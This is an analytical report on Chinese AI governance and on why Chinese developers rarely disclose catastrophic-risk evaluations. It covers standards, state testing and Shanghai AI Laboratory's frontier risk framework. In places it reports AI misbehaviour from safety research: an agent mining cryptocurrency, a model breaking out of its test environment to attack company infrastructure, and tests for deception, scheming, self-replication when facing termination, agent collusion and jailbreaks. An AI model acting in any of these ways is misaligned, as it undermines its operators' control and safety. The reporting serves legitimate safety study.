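Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI and a signatory in Beijing, has supported a pause and also argued for nearly the opposite. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he was saying that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp, but should build a stronger shield, meaning that developers should keep going and spend more on defence. Logogram notes that he showed no sign of regretting his support for the pause.

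Most of these academics disagree with the signatories about remedies, timing or which danger comes first, but they don't argue that a catastrophe is impossible. That may be partly because academics who think the subject is nonsense have little reason to give speeches about it.

### What surveys can show

A good survey would settle much of this by putting the same question about catastrophe to people who build models in China and to academics who don't. The available surveys fall far short of that.

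For *Survey* (2024), Corvino and Li questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, where many of the signatories teach, in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society. Among the worries the students rated, surveillance came first, misinformation second and existential risk third, ahead of wealth inequality, according to the version of *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 61% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. The answers show that optimism about AI and some concern about extinction can coexist on the same campuses. But the respondents were students, and few of them are likely to have trained a large model or signed a statement.

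The largest survey of researchers was worldwide. In 2023 the American research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and around 15% replied. The group asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of those who answered that question gave 5% or more, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group asked about such outcomes in four ways. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other, so the result doesn't depend on one wording.

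The 5% median may still depend on who replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions took the danger for granted. If other sceptics did the same, the true median would be lower. A bigger problem for comparing Chinese scientists with Chinese companies is that the figure combines academics with company researchers, and people in China with people everywhere else. The figure makes it hard to believe that only a few famous signatories take the idea of an AI catastrophe seriously, but it doesn't show whether developers in Beijing and Hangzhou are less worried than professors.

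### Whether concern follows people between jobs

Without a survey, individual careers are the next best evidence. If beliefs explain who speaks about catastrophic AI risk, a scientist who voices concern at a university should continue to do so after joining a company.

Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM and later led AI at the online retailer JD.com before becoming director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Logogram reports that Zhou says he has thought about AGI since 2016, but that he began speaking publicly about AI safety only more recently. He now argues that safety should advance at the same rate as capability, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" because the two would trace a 45-degree line on a graph. The timing fits the idea that his new job allowed or required him to say what he hadn't said at a company. It also fits the simpler explanation that AI became much more powerful in those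 years and many people started to worry.

Zhang Ya-Qin's career raises the same difficulty. The former Baidu president began regularly signing statements about catastrophic AI risk only after moving to Tsinghua, but he left Baidu before ChatGPT was released, when few people anywhere were signing such statements.

People who hold a university job and a company job at the same time are more informative, because changes over time don't affect the comparison. Tang Jie signed the Venice statement and is an advisor on the GLM-5 report, and his belief in the danger probably didn't depend on which job he was doing. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and chief scientist of RealAI, often speaks publicly about AI's flaws, but RealAI sells protection for AI systems, so it gains when people worry.

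There are few cases, and none clearly shows a worried academic joining a developer and then either falling silent or continuing to warn. Tang's case is still the hardest to explain if China's AI elite is divided.

### Whether worried leaders disclose more

The prediction about disclosure is easier to check. Zhipu and DeepSeek differed little in what they disclosed about catastrophic risk. By 2024, Zhipu's chief executive had signed the red lines and its chief scientist was talking about superalignment. Yet Concordia AI found in May of that year that Zhipu's paper on aligning its models treated safety as a matter of harmful, toxic or controversial content. DeepSeek, whose founder had signed nothing at the dialogues, stated in its report on DeepSeek-V2 that its ultimate aim was alignment with human values, but reported no safety benchmarks.

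Two years later the differences were still small. Zhipu and Alibaba had almost the same overall score in the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. But Zhipu answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, which is some evidence that Zhipu's leaders were more willing to discuss the subject.

Pledges have not made a clearer difference. Zhipu and other companies signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them by the following summer. It also notes that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of domestic commitments. Signing does at least show which companies are willing to make a promise.

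In the second half of 2026, companies with very different leaders began taking visible precautions within a few months of one another. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September that Zhipu was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and Moonshot was curbing Kimi's offensive cyber capabilities. DeepSeek published its risk policy in December. Zhipu's leaders had signed warnings, Moonshot's had said that fear must not halt progress, and DeepSeek's leader had told his investors nothing about the danger. A change outside the companies is a more likely cause than their leaders' beliefs, which should have led them to act at different times.

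State-backed laboratories show a similar mismatch. Huang Tiejun has written about the dangers of advanced AI since 2015, far longer than Zhou Bowen has talked about them. But Logogram finds that Zhou's laboratory does much of China's best work on dangerous capabilities, while BAAI, which Huang chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research.

A comparison of a handful of companies and laboratories is too small to rule out a modest effect from their leaders. Zhipu's leaders may well have made the company somewhat more open. But the effect is too small to explain why Chinese developers generally disclosed so little in their model reports.

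### Why a leader's silence proves little

Chinese founders rarely speak publicly about anything. OODA Loop observes that they tend to avoid the media and concentrate on building models. Liang is an extreme case. When Thorbecke wrote about DeepSeek in November 2025, Liang had not appeared in public since meeting Xi Jinping in February. When someone appears so rarely, his silence on a subject is almost no evidence of his opinion on it.

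Those who do talk have reasons to avoid this subject. One Chinese software entrepreneur would speak to Lin only anonymously because the topic was sensitive. In the autumn of 2026, founders were safest saying nothing, whatever they believed, because warning of catastrophe risked sounding like Amodei and ridiculing the danger would have contradicted Xi.

Liang has also put his name to a technical warning that he left out of a pitch to investors. Thorbecke notes that he co-authored a DeepSeek paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", though this is far from a prediction of catastrophe.

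Public statements of concern about AI risk are somewhat better evidence of belief than silence is of disbelief, but they can also mislead. Logogram thinks it plausible that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety largely to be counted among the world's farsighted scientists, especially if they took up the subject recently and have little to say about it. Prominent people may also repeat a message that officials have asked them to promote. But experts have considerable freedom where the Party has not settled on a position, so what they choose to talk about there gives some indication of what they think.

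## The view that institutional roles explain the gap

Zhipu's chief executive has signed warnings about catastrophic risk, but his company's report on GLM-5 does not discuss it. According to the role account, this is because scientists' statements and companies' model reports have different readers, and people write what their readers reward. The account does not require anyone to have changed their mind or hidden a disagreement.

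Chinese professors gain standing by advising officials and representing Chinese science abroad, and catastrophic AI risk is a good subject for both. Companies write for the regulator that can block a product, customers who want to know what the model can do, and engineers choosing a model to build on. Until recently, few of those readers wanted companies to discuss risks such as engineered pandemics.

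Andrew Yao's career fits the part of the account about academics. According to a Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Seven months later he was a leading figure in a new association that represents China abroad on AI safety, so speaking bluntly at home had evidently not damaged his standing.

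Graylin, who attended the same conference two years later, found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as "a compliance obligation rather than an independent research priority" and consider the existing rules burdensome (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Research on the most serious dangers happens mostly outside the companies. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) relays Concordia AI's count of 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and notes that the research groups are concentrated at universities.

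Graylin also found that loss of control was largely absent from developers' priorities, which the belief account would predict as well. But if companies treat safety as compliance, their safety work should closely follow the Chinese rules, which are detailed enough to check whether it does.

### From the 2023 rules to the filing

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, finalized in July 2023. Singer and colleagues note that an earlier draft was stricter and that the final text put equal emphasis on development and security. The Measures require providers to assess the safety of their services, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content.

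According to the China Media Project, a company must file a model (备案) with the Cyberspace Administration of China before legally launching it in the country, and the model must meet the regulator's standards. A developer that fails can't offer the model to the Chinese public, so its managers have much more reason to worry about the filing than about a grade from a foreign non-profit.

Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the Measures leave the practical details to supporting documents. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published technical requirements in February 2024 and turned them into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T standards are recommended rather than mandatory, but China Briefing points out that they often work as obligations in practice. The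 drafters wrote this one to support filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator another way.

### What the standard makes a company test

The full text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
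| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaking of trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 |
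| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or infrastructure | 20 |

The company must update its bank of test questions at least once a month. In the main test, people check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of the questions, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

In a separate test of refusals, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, with at least 300 questions sampled from each group. The questions it should answer come from a bank that includes China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

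The company must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It has to check the model regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) and watch for users who try to attack it.

None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. A question about making nerve gas might count under terrorism or harm to health, and a careful company could include a few, but the pass mark was designed for a different sort of danger. Even one usable recipe for a pathogen could be too many, whereas a chatbot that gives a politically unacceptable answer one time in ten is a nuisance to its owner. The tests also cover what a model writes, while three of the five Beijing red lines concern what a system can do.

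Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in a note to the English translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition between Chinese developers.

DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu and MiniMax, a Shanghai model developer, all helped draft the standard. So did Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng Yi was a professor. Institutions that employed some of the most prominent signatories therefore helped write a safety standard with no test for the dangers in the scientists' statements. Staff other than the signatories may have done the drafting, since these institutions are large. That would still fit the role account, which predicts that the same institution will warn about catastrophe in one kind of document and leave it out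 of another.

The standard's transparency clause requires a company to tell the public what its service is for, its limitations and, in summary, which models it uses. It does not mention test results, which are for the regulator. That would explain why DeepSeek's V4 report has no section on content security, although the company offers its models to the Chinese public and has very probably run these tests on a large scale. The absence of tests for biological weapons could have the same cause.

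### Whether any binding rule covers catastrophic risk

By mid-2026, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addressed frontier risk. The amended Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI, Article 20, commits the state to supporting innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the article sets no detailed obligations. In *AI Safety in China #23*, Concordia AI interprets it mainly as a policy signal. Concordia AI also found that TC260's September 2025 standards document on AI emergencies did not explicitly address frontier risks.

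Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed among the main drafters of GB/T 45654-2025, described the system in an interview. According to ChinAI's summary, Chinese regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", and does not require companies to regularly attack their own models to find weaknesses. If Zhang is right, officials may learn about dangers that are never made public.

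The rules that came later in 2026 have done little to change this. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, describes three developments that summer, on ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. The measures on human-like AI are binding and took effect on 15 July, but Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains that they apply only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", such as AI companions. The guidelines on agents come closest to changing the picture, but they deal with how agents behave in use. Chinese authorities were also building a safety benchmark for large models in July. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

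In September the Cyberspace Administration flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks, according to Concordia AI. TC260's third governance framework followed within days. Neither the warning nor the framework requires companies to run a particular test.

China may be moving toward a binding rule. Its legislature has AI legislation in its work plan for 2026, although Legal 500 had seen no official draft by August. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model law that would require developers to monitor and assess risks that could lead to catastrophe, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Compliance Week argues that officials could also extend the existing security assessment from content to capabilities without a new law, by issuing standards that define what triggers a review and what evidence developers must file. Chinese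 companies would then have to test for some of the dangers the scientists describe, but if they filed the results as they do now, those results might still not appear in their model reports.

### Test results without names

Some information about dangerous capabilities already exists in China in a form the public can't use. In July 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated eleven as medium or high risk, three as low and one as controllable, according to ChinAI. CAICT named the three companies but anonymized most of the results.

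Only six of the fifteen models came from Zhipu and DeepSeek, so at least five of the eleven riskier models were Alibaba's. But someone choosing between a Qwen and a GLM model for their company could not have looked up which was riskier.

CAICT was more open about a content security problem. It tested DeepSeek's R1 with the payments company Ant Group and named the model when it reported that 6% of R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. In the same publication, CAICT reported that harmful output from another Chinese reasoning model, which it did not name, rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it.

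Even specialists can miss such results. In 2025, Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, concluded that CAICT's safety benchmark was narrowing towards tests for hallucination. He later corrected himself because he had overlooked the detailed assessments of coding models. Ding reads CAICT's publications closely, so if he missed these assessments, most customers probably never knew they existed.

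CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, and anonymity may be one of the conditions of their cooperation. Companies can now register to have their models assessed, and CAICT then issues certificates and publicises results. A company can advertise a good result, or not register if it expects a bad one.

In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But according to Concordia AI, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and its first results were about agents that run on users' own devices. It was still unclear when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

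The July 2025 tests are evidence of what a state body knew, but they don't show that any company examined its own models. CAICT probably shared the ratings with the developers, though, since it was trying to involve them. If it did, all three companies had an outside assessment of their models' risks long before the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability evaluations in their published documents.

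### What the scientists' association can do

The scientists have their own organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but it has little power over what developers document. It debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Its supporters describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States.

According to Singer and colleagues, its members are universities such as Tsinghua, state-backed research centres such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research bodies under the industry ministry, including CAICT. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI safety and may be there to represent the development side. AI Frontiers reports that the association's website lists Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory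 and Wei Kai of CAICT among its leaders. Fu Ying, the former vice minister, has been its main public spokesperson.

CnAISDA's work is mainly diplomatic. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and now has more than 100 staff. An official from China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but its exact place in the state is unclear.

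CnAISDA's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. The initiative it presented in Paris also differs slightly between the two languages. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text calls for early warnings about such systems and doesn't mention thresholds. A threshold would be more demanding for a developer, because somebody would have to measure whether its model had crossed it.

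Representing China can also mean defending its industry. Fu Ying had signed both the Beijing and the Venice statements, but in an article about the launch she argued that open-source models, in which Chinese companies are strong, have safety advantages over closed ones. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse, but thought their openness made problems easier to find. She was directly challenging Yoshua Bengio, her fellow signatory, who had warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe.

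CnAISDA can't refuse a filing, delay a release or demand to see a company's tests. Its leaders have access to officials, which matters a good deal in China, and according to Singer and colleagues they may have influenced the country's leadership. But the same study describes the CnAISDA leaders' concerns as a minority position in policy circles, where the priorities are mainly development and competitiveness. So a developer could know exactly what Yao thinks about catastrophic risk and still have no practical reason to report on that risk.

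Standards may be their best route to the companies. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety with Zhou Bowen as chair and Wei Kai as a vice-chair. Both are leaders of CnAISDA, and they now help decide what future standards will contain. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". But TC260's priorities for the year were more conventional, and included risk grading, agents, human-like services, safeguards and data protection. By May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). People who warn about catastrophe when they speak for CnAISDA are now working mainly on more immediate problems at TC260, though a good standard on agents could also reduce the risk of losing control of them.

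### How much silence should change anyone's mind

Silence is weak evidence in these conditions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders are concerned about catastrophic risk. Suppose also that, because nobody requires the company to disclose anything, silence is 80% likely if its leaders are concerned and 95% likely if they are not.

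Now imagine 200 such companies, 100 of them concerned and 100 unconcerned. Eighty of the concerned companies say nothing, and so do 95 of the others. Of the 175 silent companies, 80 are concerned, which is 46%. The same sum in the usual form is:

(0.50 × 0.80) ÷ (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

After reading a silent report, the reader should lower the estimate from 50% to 46%, which is hardly a change.

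If everyone in a country expected concerned companies to disclose, perhaps only 20% of those companies would stay silent. There would then be 20 concerned companies among 115 silent ones, and the estimated chance that a silent company is concerned would fall to 17%. The report would still contain no disclosure and unconcerned companies would behave as before, so the drop would come entirely from the change in how often concerned companies disclose.

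Disagreements about what the silence means are largely disagreements about how likely a concerned developer was to stay silent. The Chinese rules suggest this was likely, at least until the middle of 2026, because the filing did not call for such disclosure and the leading domestic competitors weren't offering it. Zhipu, the developer whose leaders' concern is best documented, is one example, since it also left the subject out of its model report. One company is too few to estimate a percentage.

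Disclosure is more informative than silence in the first version of the example. Twenty concerned companies and five unconcerned ones publish, so a company that publishes is 80% likely to be concerned. If a regulator then required every company to publish, that figure would fall back to 50%, because the unconcerned companies would publish too.

Chinese developers answer to the same regulator and watch the same competitors, so they can all stay silent for the same reason. When they do, the tenth silent report adds very little evidence to the first. By contrast, if ten companies shared the same attitude and each decided independently whether to publish, their combined silence would lower the chance that they were concerned to about 15%.

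### Whether companies could have published anyway

The rules set only a minimum, and companies are free to do more, which is a problem for the role account. Alibaba's researchers reported that their own agent had mined cryptocurrency. DeepSeek published its risk policy in December 2026 although the governance frameworks behind it were voluntary. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax then disclosed that its new M4 model could break out of a closed test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax had also restricted some capabilities in the public version. If these companies could write about such things, the ones that didn't were making a choice, and managers who were really frightened might have chosen differently.

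Proponents of this view reply that roles work through incentives. A company that tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons has to pay specialists, and if it publishes a worrying result, competitors can use it in their sales pitches while keeping quiet about their own models. A Chinese company that reported a dangerous capability could also give the US government a reason to restrict the company.

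Liability may give companies reasons both to publish their tests and to withhold them. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a generative AI service is liable only if it was at fault, and that greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers. Published tests could help a company show that it had been careful, but they could also help a victim show that the company had known about the danger and released the model anyway.

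Companies' behaviour elsewhere gives the reply some support. All five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index had published safety frameworks, and the institute links the latest versions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. One of the five, xAI, seems to have published its framework without much sign of concern, since the institute's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Chinese companies also respond to firm demands. All three in the index label AI-written text, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes that the labelling standard has been mandatory since September 2025.

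Mistral, a French company, fits this view less well. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than most places, yet Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risks and sometimes dismiss them. Their beliefs may better explain why the company had not published one.

The role account also becomes untestable if its defenders infer from any disclosure that someone demanded it, and from any silence that nobody did. Testing it requires independent evidence that the demand came before the disclosure. If a company published a serious evaluation without pressure from regulators, investors, customers or an embarrassing incident, that would be evidence that its managers' own concern matters.

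Beliefs still play a part in this account. Companies test for what the regulator asks about, but officials chose those questions and put political content first because they thought it mattered most. Officials' beliefs may therefore explain part of the gap, even if developers' beliefs do not.

Competitors can rely less on this explanation as Chinese developers publish more. In 2024, a concerned company could omit catastrophic risk from its model report without standing out from its leading domestic competitors. After DeepSeek's and MiniMax's disclosures in December 2026, a concerned company is more likely to address the risk, so a report that omits it in 2027 would be stronger evidence of indifference than the same omission in 2024.

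## Who in China publishes catastrophic-risk evaluations

Chinese organisations publish evaluations of catastrophic risk, some of which cover models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. But the developers themselves published very few of these evaluations before the second half of 2026. Most came from outside bodies, particularly Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI.

The divided-elite account and the role account differ on why Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluates catastrophic risk. If beliefs decide what an institution publishes, as in the divided-elite account, the laboratory does these evaluations because worried people work there, and they should be as suspicious of their own models as of anyone else's. If roles decide, the laboratory does them because officials and foreign partners expect safety research from a state laboratory, and its staff might well leave the subject out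 when they write about their own models. The laboratory is a useful test of the two accounts because it also builds and releases models, under the name Intern.

### The Shanghai framework

The laboratory and Concordia AI released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models and describes it as a guideline for their developers. Such guidance is weaker than a company's promise about its own products. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI, lists twelve developers that had made such promises by late 2025. The list includes South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42, but not the laboratory or any Chinese company.

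AI45Lab's own summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divides the risks into four domains. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to do harm. The second is loss of control, which includes both the gradual weakening of human oversight and systems that actively undermine it. The third is accidents in critical infrastructure, where one mistake could set off a chain of failures. The fourth is systemic risk, which arises when AI spreads faster than laws and institutions adapt. The framework has no separate domain for politically forbidden content, the first concern of China's national standard for generative AI.

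The framework's users judge how dangerous a model is by the combination of where it operates, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. A test score alone covers only the abilities. For example, a model's ability to break into industrial control software matters more if criminals can use the model unsupervised, and more again if the software runs a city's water supply.

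The framework then sets two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, based on a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. The lines mark off three zones:

- Green: the developer can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model.
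- Red: the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

This is similar to what the scientists had proposed in Venice ten months earlier, which was to set early-warning thresholds below the red lines. But the scientists wanted governments to be able to stop a developer, and the laboratory can only recommend that a developer stop.

### What the laboratory found

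Shanghai AI Laboratory's companion study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the laboratory's thresholds to 18 models. Nine were American, eight were Chinese (all from DeepSeek or Alibaba) and one was French. The researchers tested them in seven areas. For cyberattacks, they set puzzles in which a model had to break into a server and find hidden text, and they tested whether models could find a vulnerability and turn it into a working attack without help. For biological risk, they asked models to find errors in laboratory protocols, since a model good at this could help an untrained person make a weapon. They defined self-replication as an AI agent installing a complete working copy of itself on other machines without supervision.

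In February 2026 the laboratory published a second edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 newer models and updated five of the seven areas.

| Area | July 2025 result (18 models) | February 2026 update (13 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | Harder scenarios; models still failed puzzles that needed long planning |
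| Biological and chemical risks | Most models may be in the yellow zone | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models were significantly more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Flaws in 1–5% of the training data were enough to make models dishonest on other subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools |
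| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New scenario in which the model faces termination |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given | None |

No model crossed a red line in July 2025. The seven areas cover four of the five Beijing red lines fairly well, but the fifth, power seeking, has no test of its own. DeepSeek and Alibaba could have quoted these mostly reassuring results in their later model reports without any downside. Results for older models would have proved little about V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max, but they would at least have shown readers that the question of catastrophic risk existed.

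Some of the reassuring results are weaker than they look. The test for uncontrolled AI research measured whether a model pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. A model could pass it and still be very good at AI research, so the result is no evidence that these models lacked the ability to improve themselves. For biology and chemistry, the researchers said they could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and that they would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen before saying more. They also noticed that newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

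A larger problem is that 13 of the 18 models, including all eight Chinese ones, had open weights. The framework recommends controlled deployment for models in the yellow zone. If most of the open-weight models really were in that zone for biological and chemical risk, the recommendation came too late, because people had already downloaded them and nobody could control their deployment.

The second edition covered eight Chinese models from six developers. Alibaba had been included before, while Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent were new. None of the models came from DeepSeek. The Zhipu model was GLM-4.7, which Zhipu used as a baseline when it advertised GLM-5's improvement at finding software flaws. A Chinese state laboratory, not Zhipu, wrote this public study of GLM-4.7's catastrophic risks.

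Liu and colleagues expanded their simulated cyberattacks to 32 environments. In the separate hacking puzzles, models often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes. The researchers also tested remedies. One made models' opinions shift up to 62% less under persuasion, without making the models less capable. Reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against the unsafe habits they had picked up.

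The edition has no new results on biological and chemical risks, the area where the first edition's findings were least reassuring. Its summary table also no longer assigns zones, so readers can't easily see whether the newer models had moved closer to a red line.

### The models it did not test

Neither edition includes an Intern model. The researchers said they chose models from "major research institutions and industry leaders" and wanted a range of sizes, open and closed models, successive versions, and models with and without special training in reasoning. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a major research institution, and an Intern model would have fitted these criteria. It would also have been the easiest model to study, because the researchers' own colleagues had built it.

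Someone who uses one of the laboratory's Intern models can't learn from either edition which zone it is in. Yet the framework is meant to advise anyone who develops a general-purpose model, and that includes the laboratory. There are respectable reasons to leave Intern out. Readers may trust an evaluator more if it doesn't grade its own work, and far more people use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models.

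This is modest evidence for the role account. If the laboratory published risk evaluations mainly because its people were frightened of advanced AI, they would probably have tested their own models among the first. The omission makes more sense if evaluating risk and building models are separate jobs at the laboratory. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had been asked to include Intern and had refused, but nothing suggests that this happened.

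Concordia AI reports that, in another project, the laboratory used reinforcement learning to make its own model SafeWork-R1 safer, and that the developers claim the model acquired "intrinsic safety reasoning". The laboratory announced SafeWork-R1 and other safety projects together with the framework, so people would expect the model's documentation to discuss safety, which they wouldn't expect of an ordinary model release.

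### What Zhou Bowen has said

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, supplied the idea behind the framework. He first presented his "45-degree law" at the 2024 World AI Conference, where he also suggested yellow and red lines for AI, and the framework appeared a year later. His Tsinghua web page lists the July 2025 study by Chen, Lu and colleagues among his works, and he co-authored the second edition.

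In his 2025 speech Zhou went further and proposed five levels of advanced AI with matching safety standards. An AI at the fourth level, which he called "Architect", would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields. Zhou thinks such an AI should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to keep it safe, though it is hard to say how anyone would test for them.

Zhou's position is milder than Zeng Yi's or Andrew Yao's. He does not seem to have predicted that AI will kill people on a large scale, and his law doesn't require anyone to slow down as long as safety keeps up, so a company founder could agree with it. His laboratory's study, which he co-wrote, uses stronger language than his speeches. It describes risks that could escalate quickly and seriously threaten public health, national security and social stability.

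His law has also brought the laboratory recognition. At the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under China's main economic planning agency, singled out the law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety, according to Concordia AI. Another of the laboratory's researchers, Wang Yingchun, wrote a commentary on the national AI safety governance framework for the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China. China Daily reports that Wang saw a "major leap" in the framework's purpose, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

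A state laboratory that works on catastrophic risk can thus expect praise from officials and a part in explaining policy. DeepSeek or Alibaba could expect much less from publishing the same tests, and might lose customers. Zhou may be sincere, but given these incentives we would expect a good deal of safety research from his laboratory even if he were only moderately worried.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

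Concordia AI also evaluates models, through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it says is the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of the first report (third quarter of 2025), the platform tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI wanted to run the same tests on every developer's models and repeat them, because companies' assessments of their own models are hard to compare and not independently checked, and one-off studies by outsiders can't show a trend.

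Each model gets a capability score, a safety score, and a risk index in each area. A very capable model can have a low index if it is also safe. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas, although these models were among the most capable. The highest index any model had reached rose over the year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

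Much of this rise reflects better performance on the underlying tests. In a year, the best score on a benchmark of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7, and the best score on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 25 to 40. Four models did better than human experts at finding errors in biological protocols. In their warning, the scientists who met in London the following April made the same point about laboratory troubleshooting, which measurements published by a Chinese organisation already supported.

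Safeguards had not kept up with capabilities. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe. Only the GPT and Claude families reliably resisted a set of 31 methods for bypassing refusals.

The risk indices of DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early in the year and then fell, while Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. The falls could mean that the three developers had improved their safeguards against misuse without writing about it, which would fit the role account, or that they had trained their models to refuse more of everything. Any improvement can't have gone far in biology, since DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models refused hardly any of the dangerous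 virology questions in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

Loss of control is harder to measure than misuse. Concordia AI relied partly on an honesty test, reasoning that a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80, and nearly a third scored below 50. A low score is a sensible early warning, but a model could answer honestly in a test and still resist being switched off, or fail the test and be too weak to escape human control.

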